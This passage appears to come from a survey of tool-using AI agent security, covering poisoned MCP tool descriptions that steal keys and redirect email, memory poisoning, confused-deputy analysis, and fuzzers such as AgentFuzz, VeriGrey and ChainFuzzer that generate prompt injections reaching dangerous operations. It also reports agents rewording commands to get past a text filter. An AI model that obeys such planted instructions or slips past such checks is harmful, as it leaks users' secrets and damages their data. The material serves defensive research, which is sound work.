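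The researchers check the outcome with programs rather than a model, which makes the results easier to trust than STAC's on this point. One program compares the files before and after each run, and others listen on local network ports for a secret token planted in the data. For attacks with delayed effects, they also run a build afterwards.

Without added protection, agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 72.9 per cent of the attack tasks, compared with 79.4 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 84.5 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the core tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time in six of the eight categories of harm. Its success rate was 57 per cent for injected shell commands, where quoting errors caused some attempts to fail, and 6 per cent for hidden network tunnels, where most runs stalled. Attacks that began with hidden instructions succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks.

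Shah and Kathrotia call the rise across the three models a scaling law, which is too strong a claim for three models from one family. It is plausible, as they argue, that a model that plans better and recovers from errors will also finish more attacks. Their counts for Gemini 3.5 Flash don't quite agree. The task groups add up to 265 successes, seven more than the overall figure of 258, although the researchers excluded only six runs. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

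They also ran five scanners on the 32 tools, one tool at a time, and the scanners flagged none. Each tool was designed to be harmless on its own, so the scanners were right to pass it. But the result means that an organisation can't conclude that a set of tools is safe just because each tool passes a scan.

CompGuard, the defence that Shah and Kathrotia propose, gives each tool short-lived permissions, tracks which data derives from secrets, and enforces limits in the operating system kernel. It blocked every attack that reached a forbidden operation, although in two runs a trace of the attack appeared before the block took effect. Agents still solved 98 of 100 harmless developer tasks. Shah and Kathrotia produced these results themselves, on their own benchmark. The defence also needs an accurate declaration of what each tool may access.

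A simpler filter, which searched commands for dangerous text, didn't reduce shell injection. Agents succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks with the filter and 17 without it, a difference that could be chance. The filter didn't help because the model reworded the commands it rejected.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attack can begin with the tool descriptions in the prompt, before anyone sends the agent a ticket or a file. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this on Cursor, a coding assistant. A malicious MCP server offered a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description included instructions that an ordinary user would never see. They directed the model to read certain private files and pass their contents in an extra argument.

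The model treated this text as instructions for using the tool. Cursor read the files and then called the adding tool with their contents, which gave the server's operator the user's access keys and a configuration file that often holds passwords for other services. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog box didn't show the full argument, so the user couldn't see what they were approving.

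In a second demonstration, Cursor connected to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and the malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description now contained a false rule about the email tool. Cursor sent every message to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool, so the trace may list only trusted tools, with a wrong address among the arguments.

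Invariant Labs recommended that MCP clients show users the full descriptions, control the flow of data between servers, and store a checksum of each description. The checksum detects changes made after the user has approved a description, but it doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start. The notice does not report a fix by Cursor.

Both demonstrations used short tasks. *SEAL* (2026) found that earlier attacks of this kind become less effective in realistic work with many rounds of tool calls, and presented a version that lasts substantially longer. A short test can therefore overstate the danger of a simple poisoned description. Testers who run longer tasks can still underestimate what a better attacker would achieve if they try only simple poisoned descriptions.

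### Poisoned memory

Memory can preserve an attacker's influence after the original text has left the prompt. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied documents that make an assistant store a false fact about its user, such as a preference for sending exported files to a certain address. Three things must happen for the attack to work. The assistant has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. The probability of success is therefore

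P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved).

The models differed most in whether they stored the false memory. When the attacker wanted to influence later actions and the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.4 stored it in 97 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 per cent. With every model, the assistant retrieved the memory at least 94 per cent of the time when a later task was related to it, but only 13 to 18 per cent of the time when the task was unrelated. Once a related memory was in the prompt, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on it in 60 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89 per cent. All three steps succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of attacks on related tasks, depending on the model.

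Pulipaka and colleagues confirmed the storage step on the public websites of three assistants. They planted text in a document that the user gave the assistant to read. The model treated the text as a fact to remember, and the memory tool saved it, so it could influence later conversations. This worked in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude with Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded in their own tests, so the figures show that the flaw exists in real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

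As a remedy, they tested stronger instructions against saving memories from outside documents. For false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, the best version cut GPT-5.5's storage rate from 99.8 to 1.2 per cent. An attack adapted to the new instructions raised that rate to 15.2 per cent, and the same adaptation raised Kimi K2.6's rate from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent.

The danger also depends on the kind of memory attacked. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separates memories of facts and experiences from procedural memory, which records how to do a task. It treats procedural memory as the more serious target because this memory directly governs what the agent does. The paper's attacks on two agents succeeded 50 per cent of the time on average.

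The software that manages memory also matters. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added malicious text to one tool result and then gave the agent further ordinary tasks. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and tuned the text to each system. The table gives the results for runs in which all the tasks came from one area of work.

| Memory system | Runs in which the attack worked at once | Runs in which it worked at least once later | Share of later tasks affected |
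|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 30% |

With every system, the attack worked in more runs after the poisoned session than during it. The later sessions gave the attack more opportunities, but a test that stopped after one session would have missed many of these failures. Sometimes the agent acted on the false memory and then saved a record of the action, which gave later sessions another copy of the false information to retrieve.

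Those runs began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In longer runs that mixed four areas of work, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The attack then affected between 0 and 5.3 per cent of later tasks, less than in the same mixed runs without that history. With Memora it still worked at least once in 45 per cent of runs. A tester who wants a realistic figure should therefore start with the memory of a long-time user.

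### When the user orders every step

A sequence of tool calls can destroy data without anyone crossing a security boundary. Suppose a developer asks the assistant on her own laptop to compress her notes, delete the originals and then delete all ZIP files, as in the STAC example. The judge in that study would record a successful attack, but the notes belong to her and she could have deleted them herself. A good assistant would warn her that she is about to lose them. If it doesn't, that is a failure of safety or design.

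The same requests would cross a security boundary if the notes belonged to a colleague and the assistant's account had more rights than the developer's, because she could then use the assistant to destroy something she couldn't destroy herself. Li and colleagues' threat model, in which the user is the attacker, therefore suits a bank or a shared office system. A tester who reuses their cases should first check who owns what the last call damages.

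Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that refuses dangerous commands and another that writes files. A user can write a forbidden operation into a script with the file tool, then have the command tool run the script. The paper's threat model assumes a remote user without special privileges, who would be breaking in by doing this. The machine's owner, who can already run the command in a terminal, would only be bypassing a rule she is free to remove.

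Ownership doesn't settle every case, because the person who submits an instruction may not have written it. Shah and Kathrotia trust the developer at the keyboard but count a work order written by an outsider as a possible attack, even when someone pastes it into the agent. If the developer pastes in a stranger's ticket and the agent leaks her passwords, the stranger has crossed a boundary with her unwitting help. The harness may record the ticket as her own message, so a tester can't tell from the trace alone whether she or a stranger wrote it.

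Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security firm Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when it detected a click, but didn't check that the user had made it. Another browser extension could therefore forge a click and cause Claude to read the user's email without the user's request.

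## Whether these flaws differ in kind from model flaws and software flaws

A model-to-tool vulnerability involves a model, which one company trains, and ordinary software, which another company usually writes. It could be a flaw in the model, a flaw in the software or a new kind of flaw. Which of these it is affects who has to repair it and what skills a red team needs.

### Three cases compared

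When a user talks a chatbot with no tools out of its safety training and it writes an abusive letter, the flaw is in the model. An old order form on the shop's website has a software flaw if it pastes whatever a visitor types into a database query, because a visitor who types SQL can then read every order. The support assistant has something in common with both when a customer steers it into looking up order 1043, which belongs to someone else.

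| | Chatbot writes an abusive letter | Order form open to SQL injection | Assistant looks up a stranger's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the fault | The model's learned behaviour | The line of code that builds the query | The model's choice of order number and the missing ownership check |
| Repeatability | Varies between runs | The same input works every time | The model's request varies, but the tool carries out every request it receives |
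| Who can fix it | Mainly the model's developer | The website's developer | The application's developer, and sometimes the model's |
| What a fix guarantees | A lower failure rate | Visitors' text can't act as SQL in that query | Training lowers the rate, while an ownership check blocks every such lookup through that tool |

The difference in repeatability affects how much protection a repair gives. Once the form uses a parameterised query, the attack fails every time. Training that cuts a model's failure rate from 50 to 1 per cent is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

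Testing the model alone can't show how serious the assistant's flaw is. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### Which repair would be enough

Two counterfactual questions help locate the flaw. Would the harm disappear if the model were perfect and the tools stayed the same? Would it disappear if the tools were properly restricted and the model stayed the same? Here, a perfect model follows instructions only from people entitled to give them and reasons well, but it has only the information the harness provides. A properly restricted tool refuses any call that the person behind the request has no right to make.

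Sometimes fixing either the model or the software is enough. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes an agent that manages a merchant's payments. An attacker's text leads the model to request that future payouts go to the attacker's account. A perfect model would never make this request. To test the software fix, Mellafe Zuvic left out the model and gave the harmful call directly to LangChain, which changed the payout account. When a small program checked the account against a list of verified ones, it rejected the same call. In a replica of a payment agent, GLM-4.5 Air and GPT-4o mini each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and the program blocked every attempt.

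That check works whatever caused the request, even if someone tampered with the model during training. But the list of accounts has to come from outside the model, or the text that corrupts the request could corrupt the list too. Mellafe Zuvic also examined the code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and a payments toolkit from Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but none checks by default whether a particular call and its values are allowed.

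A perfect model may not be enough for the support assistant. If the harness doesn't show the model which customer wrote the ticket, the model can't determine that order 1043 belongs to someone else. It could refuse to look up any order, but then the assistant would be useless. An ownership check in the tool solves the problem.

David C describes a recruiter's program in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV. This flaw needs the opposite repair. Suppose the program sends an interview invitation to everyone it approves. It must be able to approve any candidate, so permissions cannot distinguish a deserved approval from one caused by the hidden text. David C cites a design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. The rule suits an assistant that reads strangers' email,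 but it would stop the recruiter's program from approving anyone, because candidates have no right to approve themselves.

Other cases look like the CV but are ordinary permission problems. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a cooking assistant to order the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe's website can properly influence what the assistant buys. But the page also contains an instruction about which of the user's payment methods to use, and only the user should decide that.

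Siu and colleagues call this a violation, but it doesn't meet their formal definition. The definition exempts an outsider's instruction whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, and they say that paying with the named method does serve it. A tool that accepts a payment method only from the user would reject the outsider's instruction without anyone having to judge whether it serves the task.

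Repairing both the model and the tool can also fail to stop a harmful email. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of a request for a travel refund which states that the head of department has approved it. The harm depends on whether the statement is true. Even a perfect model can't tell whether it is true from the email, and the payment tool must be able to pay refunds that have been approved.

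They prove a limited theorem about such cases. If an honest email and a fraudulent one give the agent exactly the same evidence, the agent must pay both claims with the same probability *p*, whatever its policy. It pays the fraudulent claim with probability *p* and refuses the honest one with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

The theorem is weaker than the claim in the paper's title. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, it doesn't prove that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. If the payment tool looks up the approval in the finance department's records, the evidence for the two emails differs, and restricting the tool is enough again.

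They tested two of Meta's injection classifiers, which examined only the email text, on 4,200 pairs of emails they had written. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, and one version claimed that the user or the organisation had already authorised the assistant to act. The classifiers told the versions apart about as well as guessing would, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This isn't surprising, since the emails contained none of the usual phrases of an attack.

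In one test, training against injection made a model more likely to send a reply the user had not authorised. The user had allowed the assistant only to read and summarise, but the email claimed that a reply was authorised. Llama 3.3 70B replied in 54 per cent of cases, while SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist injection, replied in 88 per cent. Both models replied almost as often when the email made no such claim, so most of these failures came from ignoring the user's limits rather than from the false claim.

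### The confused deputy

The confused deputy is older than language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a protected folder, so the company gave the compiler permission to write there. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one customer named the billing file, which was in the same folder, the compiler used its permission to overwrite the company's billing records.

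Asking who was to blame, Hardy points out that the code that wrote the output had been correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because the folder held other sensitive files. Banning writes to the whole folder could have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

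His solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't give it one for the billing file unless the customer already has it. The same idea would protect the support assistant. If the harness gave the lookup tool access only to the current customer's orders, the model could still request order 1043, but the request would fail.

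A capability doesn't help with the CV, because the program needs the same authority for honest and dishonest candidates. *Silent Egress* (2026), which discusses agents that read web pages, argues that in the traditional problem it is unclear whom the deputy serves, whereas for a language model it is unclear what the user intended. A user who asks an agent to read a page has authorised the agent to process the page's text, but not to follow instructions in it.

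Researchers use the term "confused deputy" in two senses. David C applies it to prompt injection generally. Siu and colleagues reserve it for cases where a legitimate user gets an agent to do something the user has no right to do, such as show every employee's salary. *SudoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, also separates the two problems. Its confused-deputy tests come in pairs that differ in what the user is allowed to do. In one group of its injection tests, the pairs differ in whether a document comes from an authenticated source. Testing both matters because an agent could respect its user's permissions and still follow instructions in a stranger's document.

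*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats injection and authorisation as one problem approached from two directions. Filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority addresses only the symptom, and limiting authority without tracking untrusted influence leaves part of the cause in place. The payout account and CV examples support this, since limits on authority stop one attack but not the other.

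### Prompt injection and SQL injection

David C's case against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is partly historical. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. By his account, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins. He fears that developers will repeat the pattern by adding language models to most applications before designing for prompt injection.

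He argues that a model only predicts the next token, so it has no equivalent of a parameterised query. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the model's design doesn't enforce.

He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a model. They should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

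This argument applies fully to the CV but much less to the payout account. A check against a list of verified accounts gives the same guarantee whether a person or a model supplies the account number. No comparable guarantee exists for the model's choice among actions the user is allowed to take. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that formal limits on an agent's actions, such as this check, give strong guarantees but make the agent less flexible.

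Conventional checks also have bugs, but these can usually be fixed exactly. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's program let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results. The program checked only whether the amount exceeded the limit, and this value never counts as greater than anything. The corrected version requires a finite amount between zero and the limit. No similar change to a language model would guarantee that it ignores every hidden instruction in a CV.

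### Whether AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming

The same question arises about the testers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming is cyber red-teaming applied to a new domain, and that the two kinds of team should merge.

One argument for testing models and conventional software together is that attackers target the weakest component of a system, whether it is a model or a web server. A red team is meant to imitate attackers, so it isn't doing its job if it tests only one kind of component. In the case of TicketOracle, a test website with an unprotected administration interface, a team that examined only the model might never have found the interface, and one that tested the site only from outside couldn't have connected to it.

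Their next premise is that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, as the packing list and the attachment tool did. The right controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts. Both points are good reasons to test whole systems, but they don't show that cyber red teams should lead the work, because a separate AI discipline could do it too.

The case for merging therefore depends mostly on two practices that cyber teams already have. Before a test, they agree with the system's owner on rules of engagement, which set the scope, threat model, limits and legal protection for the testers. Afterwards, they follow established procedures for telling affected companies about a flaw before publishing it. Sinha and colleagues say that AI teams often lack both, and that extending the existing practices would be faster and cheaper than creating new ones. In their example, researchers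 found a flaw that let them extract training data from models and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same flaw.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a similar position in 2024. Its *AI Red Teaming* treats AI red teaming as part of software testing, a field with more than four decades of experience, and advises AI evaluators to avoid "reinventing the wheel".

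Sinha and colleagues support their argument with an earlier review's comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, and no cyber paper did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing the terms of a test beforehand, scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software.

The contrast partly follows from how the review sorted the papers, since papers on AI red-teaming naturally describe attacks on AI. Published papers are also an imperfect guide to what working teams do. The separation was never complete, since the first prompt-to-SQL study and LLMSmith both followed attacks through a model into conventional software in 2023.

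On the opposing view, AI systems differ so much from other software that their testers need separate institutions. According to Sinha and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues propose separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and Bucknall and Trager propose separate bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Sinha and colleagues also cite *AI Red Teaming* (2025), in which Peterson argues that models behave unpredictably and respond to subtle manipulation in ways that are hard to detect with standard tests. Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, an AI security company, and so has a commercial interest in the distinction.

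The argument from opacity is stronger than Sinha and colleagues' reply that some ordinary software, such as programs whose source code is secret, is opaque too. The company that wrote such a program can read the code and find the faulty line, whereas a model's developer has all its parameters and often still can't explain why the model obeyed one hidden instruction and ignored another.

Unpredictable failures are less of an obstacle. Ordinary programs also have faults that appear only on some runs, for example when two operations happen to overlap. Testers handle these faults by repeating the test under varied conditions, and Sinha and colleagues recommend much the same for models.

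They also accept that many well-known AI weaknesses have no patch. Researchers have spent more than a decade on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, and have made little progress on preventing them. But cybersecurity also has weaknesses that can't be patched. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design and too widespread to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking particular attacks, making others harder to carry out and adding further layers of defence.

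A flaw with no patch can still be a cybersecurity flaw, although such flaws are the exception in cybersecurity and common in AI. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each occurrence in a product as a separate vulnerability. Under that scheme, prompt injection could stay open as a class while the payment agent's missing account check is recorded and fixed separately.

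Some of the remaining disagreement is only about how to divide the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2023 that some experts consider attacking a model with prompts closer to stress-testing software than to traditional cyber red-teaming. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta criticise the field's focus on individual models and propose separate red-teaming for models and for whole systems. Sinha and colleagues could accept that arrangement, since they also want AI specialists in the combined teams. For instance, they recommend bringing in psychologists when a test covers psychological harm to users, which cyber teams have seldom had to consider.

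The two sides do disagree over whether AI flaws need their own disclosure centres and bounty programmes. The existing system works well for the payout account, because a tester can report the missing check to the application's developer, who can add it and close the report. It works poorly for the CV, because the application's developer cannot fix the flaw by removing a permission. The report also has to go to the model's developer, who can lower the failure rate but may never be able to mark the flaw as fixed.

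## Fuzzing the path from prompt to dangerous operation

A tester who suspects the missing ownership check on order 1043 can easily confirm it. But an application may have dozens of tools and hundreds of calls to risky functions, too many to check by hand. Researchers have therefore turned to fuzzing, and have had to redesign much of it for agents.

### Why ordinary fuzzers fail

A conventional fuzzer can try many useless inputs because each run of a small program takes almost no time. Each run of an agent includes several model calls, and Liu and colleagues found that waiting for the model was the main bottleneck in their tests. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most 100 runs per test campaign in their main experiments, which is too few to waste on scrambled tickets.

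Directed fuzzing saves runs when the tester already knows which operation is dangerous. The fuzzer maps the program's possible paths in advance, then favours inputs whose runs came closest to that operation. *SeedSmith* (2026) points out that these distances are unreliable when the map lacks some of the calls between functions. In an agent, the map often lacks the most important call, the one from the harness to the tool. The harness looks up the function only after the model gives it a tool's name, so the code doesn't show which tool will run.

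Distance in the code can be misleading even when the map of the code is complete. Liu and colleagues describe an agent with tools for web search, document search, and document search with a permission check. Only the last tool contains a dangerous operation. In the code, a request that triggers web search may be as far from that operation as one that triggers ordinary document search. But the document request is much closer in meaning, and may only need to mention permissions to reach the operation.

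Branch coverage reveals little about which tool a model chose, but it can show which parts of the harness remain untested. Some harness code runs only when the model's output takes a certain form. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) sampled 700 such conditions and found that existing tests exercised every outcome for 26 per cent of them and no outcome for 50 per cent. Varying tool calls alone may not reach a flaw in that untested code.

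A model can also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next, so a fuzzer may discard a good input because the model happened to choose another tool, or keep a poor one that worked by luck. AgentFuzz, which Liu and colleagues built, reduces this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to 0. However, users may run the real product at a higher temperature and see behaviour that the test never produced.

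### AgentFuzz

Liu and colleagues presented AgentFuzz at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. AgentFuzz starts from a list of functions that can do damage, such as those that run code or commands, query databases or fetch web addresses. It finds every place where the application calls one of these functions and traces the calls backwards as far as it can. In the agent with three search tools, the trace leads from `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, to a method called `similarity_search` in a tool called `ElasticsearchPermissionCheck`. The trace ends there because no line of code connects the harness to that tool.

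To bridge this gap, AgentFuzz relies on the descriptive names developers give tools, which suggest what a user would have to ask for. It uses GPT-4o to turn the chain of names into a request that should trigger the tool. For a chain from `calculator` to `eval`, the request might be to calculate 3 × (4 + 5).

AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent, records which functions run, and computes a score:

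score = 0.5 × *M* + 0.5 × 1/*d* − 0.2 × *s* − 0.1 × *c*

*M* is a mark from 0 to 10 that GPT-4o gives for how well the recorded functions match the target in meaning, and *d* is the shortest distance from any of them to the sink. The last two terms stop the search from getting stuck. *s* counts how often AgentFuzz has already selected this request, and *c* counts how often it has selected the same chain. A request with a mark of 8 and a distance of 4, selected once before, scores 4 + 0.125 − 0.3 = 3.825. With these settings, distance has little effect on the score, because at one step or more from the sink it adds at most half a point, while the mark for meaning can add five.

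AgentFuzz changes the highest-scoring request in one of two ways. If the agent chose the wrong tool, GPT-4o rewords the request, using a record of earlier attempts and their scores. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the path, AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver to compute a value that meets the condition. In the permission-checking tool, for instance, the search text had to contain a certain keyword. AgentFuzz then finds the longest stretch of text shared by the request and the tool's argument, and puts the new value there.

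Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value, such as an instruction to print the number 1, and checks whether that value reaches the sink too.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents with web interfaces, all running on GPT-4o. The agents' code called dangerous functions in 828 places. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all were exploitable. The paper's summary and table of applications report 23 CVE identifiers for the flaws, but one passage gives 27. Testing took an average of 3.5 hours of processor time per agent, and model fees averaged at most $6.90.

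In 14 of the 34 cases, the researchers needed extra text to overcome the model's defences once they replaced the harmless value with a harmful one. Testers who used only openly harmful values could have missed these flaws and mistaken the model's defences for protection in the application.

LLMSmith, the earlier tool that searches code without running it, found 10 of the 34 flaws in the same agents and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz raised none, because it reports a flaw only after a test value has reached the sink. LLMSmith missed 16 flaws because its list of dangerous functions had only three entries, and a longer list might have caught many of them. It missed nine others because it couldn't follow the indirect calls that are common in Python.

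The paper gives AgentFuzz's recall, the share of real flaws it found, as 97 per cent. That figure is too favourable, because 34 of the 35 flaws on the reference list were AgentFuzz's own findings. A random sample of 83 calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe gives a better indication. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found one real flaw. If the same proportion held for all the calls that AgentFuzz passed, it would have missed about ten flaws and its recall would be nearer 80 per cent, though one case is too few for a firm estimate. The missed flaw was in an agent called Devika, which stored the attacker's text and passed it to the sink only in a later message. AgentFuzz can't find flaws of this kind because it tests one prompt at a time.

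The researchers also removed parts of AgentFuzz to see what each contributed. It found 19 flaws when it started from standard attack prompts instead of requests written from tool names, and 25 when it used the written requests but didn't mutate them. When it selected requests at random, it found 26. When it ranked them by distance, the standard guide in directed fuzzing, without the score for meaning, it found 27, one more than with random selection.

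### VeriGrey

AgentFuzz assumes that the attacker is the user. Zhang and colleagues built VeriGrey, published in March 2026, for an attacker who controls something the agent reads, such as the reply from an MCP server. VeriGrey doesn't look for sinks in the code. The tester supplies an ordinary user task, a list of attacker goals, and a program that checks whether the agent has carried out each goal. VeriGrey adds a few lines of code that log every tool call, and then works as follows:

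1. It writes a text for each goal from a fixed template, places the text where the agent will read it, runs the user task and records the sequence of tool calls.
2. It selects one of the texts and decides how many variants to make. The text earns one variant if its run used a new tool, one if it contained a new step from one tool to another, and one if the whole sequence was new.
3. A model writes the variants. It receives the user's task, the goal, the failed text and the resulting tool calls, and adapts the new text to the user's task.
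4. VeriGrey runs the agent on each variant. It saves those that achieve a goal, and returns those that fail but produce a new sequence to the pool.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the support assistant has so far only looked up orders and sent replies. A tester plants a note in the courier's tracking result, and the assistant calls `make_packing_list` before it replies. The attack fails because no address leaks, and a blackbox fuzzer would record only that failure. VeriGrey would record a new tool, a new step and a new sequence, then keep the note and make three variants of it.

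The paper is unclear about what makes a sequence new. VeriGrey logs each call's arguments along with the tool's name, but the rule for variants refers only to tools. If arguments count, almost every run will look new, but if they don't, a harmless shell command will look the same as a destructive one.

Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a blackbox fuzzer of their own on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They ran one campaign for each of its 97 user tasks. The table shows the average percentage of attacker goals that the agent carried out at least once in a campaign, with GPT-4.1 as the target model.

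| Version | All goals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7 | 88.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 |
| Without tool-call feedback | 59.6 | 79.1 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| Without adapting texts to the user's task | 44.0 | 60.2 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| Blackbox fuzzer | 37.7 | 55.2 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

VeriGrey's main idea as a greybox fuzzer is tool-call feedback, but better-adapted text contributed more than twice as much. Feedback mattered most for the hard goals, where removing it halved the success rate. This makes sense because hard goals usually take more steps, and feedback preserves partial progress towards them.

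VeriGrey's lead was smaller with other target models. It achieved 81.7 per cent of goals against Qwen3 235B, compared with 67.6 per cent for the blackbox fuzzer, and 47.4 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 36.8 per cent. In every test the target model also wrote the attack texts, so the low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash may mean that it resisted attacks well or that it wrote weak ones.

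The researchers then added defences to the GPT-4.1 agents and ran both fuzzers on about a third of the tasks. Repeating the user's request to the model after every tool call cut the blackbox fuzzer's success rate from 41.2 to 17.4 per cent, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7 to 65.2. A developer who had used only the blackbox fuzzer would have greatly overestimated this defence. A tool filter, which has the model list the tools it needs before it starts and blocks the rest, cut VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4 per cent. With no attack under way, the agents completed 81.7 per cent of the users' tasks with the filter and 85.0 per cent without it. A classifier trained to detect injections cut VeriGrey's success rate to 21.6 per cent, but also cut the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks to 50.4 per cent.

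The researchers also tested two agents in real-world use. For Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, they set up an MCP server with a malicious security scanner. They asked the agent to fix a bug and then scan its work, and let it act without confirmation. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The ten attacker goals included stealing access keys and changing system settings. VeriGrey achieved nine of them, and the blackbox fuzzer achieved six.

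The three additional attacks exploited a flaw in the software. Gemini CLI confines many of its tools to the project's folder, but its command-line tool can read and write elsewhere. The developers can fix this without improving the model's ability to recognise attacks. The tenth goal required the agent to install a program first, and no text got it to do so.

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people extend with skills, which are packages that combine a script with written instructions for the model. The researchers started with 74 skills that scanners had flagged as suspicious and chose ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in a trace. With each of the three models tested, only one of the ten worked in its original form. After VeriGrey rewrote the skills, using up to 20 runs for each, ten worked with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. So a model that rejects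 the malicious skills already in circulation may still carry out rewritten versions of them. The researchers didn't run a blackbox fuzzer on OpenClaw for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from VeriGrey's feedback.

### ChainFuzzer

*ChainFuzzer*, also from March 2026, describes a fuzzer for flaws that involve several tools. Like AgentFuzz, it works backwards from the sink. It marks a tool as dangerous only if the tool's input can influence a risky operation inside it, which rules out a tool that always runs the same command. It then looks for other tools that could supply that input, either directly or through stored data. Many of the resulting chains make no sense, so a model discards those that no realistic task would need.

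The researchers tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. ChainFuzzer marked 199 tools as dangerous and extracted 2,388 candidate chains. The researchers checked a sample of 200 chains by hand, and 183 were correct at every link.

The next stage is to get the agent to follow a chain. In the support assistant, for example, a chain might run from `make_packing_list` to `attach_file`. A model writes a request for these steps in order, the assistant carries it out, and ChainFuzzer compares the trace with the chain. If the assistant makes the list but then attaches the returns form, the model changes only the part of the request about the attachment, so that it names the new file. ChainFuzzer repeats this repair until the agent follows the whole chain five times in a row.

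On the 200 sampled chains, the agents followed the intended chain in 27.05 per cent of runs with the first version of the prompt and 95.45 per cent with the repaired version. Without the repairs, a tester would often have concluded that an application was safe when the prompt was just badly worded. Of the 2,388 chains, 2,213 ended up with a prompt that worked in all five attempts.

ChainFuzzer then places a test value in the user's request or in content that a tool will read. If the model blocks the value, ChainFuzzer tries other forms of it. An oracle designed for the type of sink checks whether the test succeeded. With GPT-5.1 running the agents and GPT-4o doing the fuzzer's own work, ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws, 302 of which needed more than one tool, in 19 of the 20 applications.

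It found 96 flaws without prompt repair, 132 without varying the test values, and 63 without chain extraction. The full result includes exactly 63 single-tool flaws, so the last figure is not separate evidence that chains matter.

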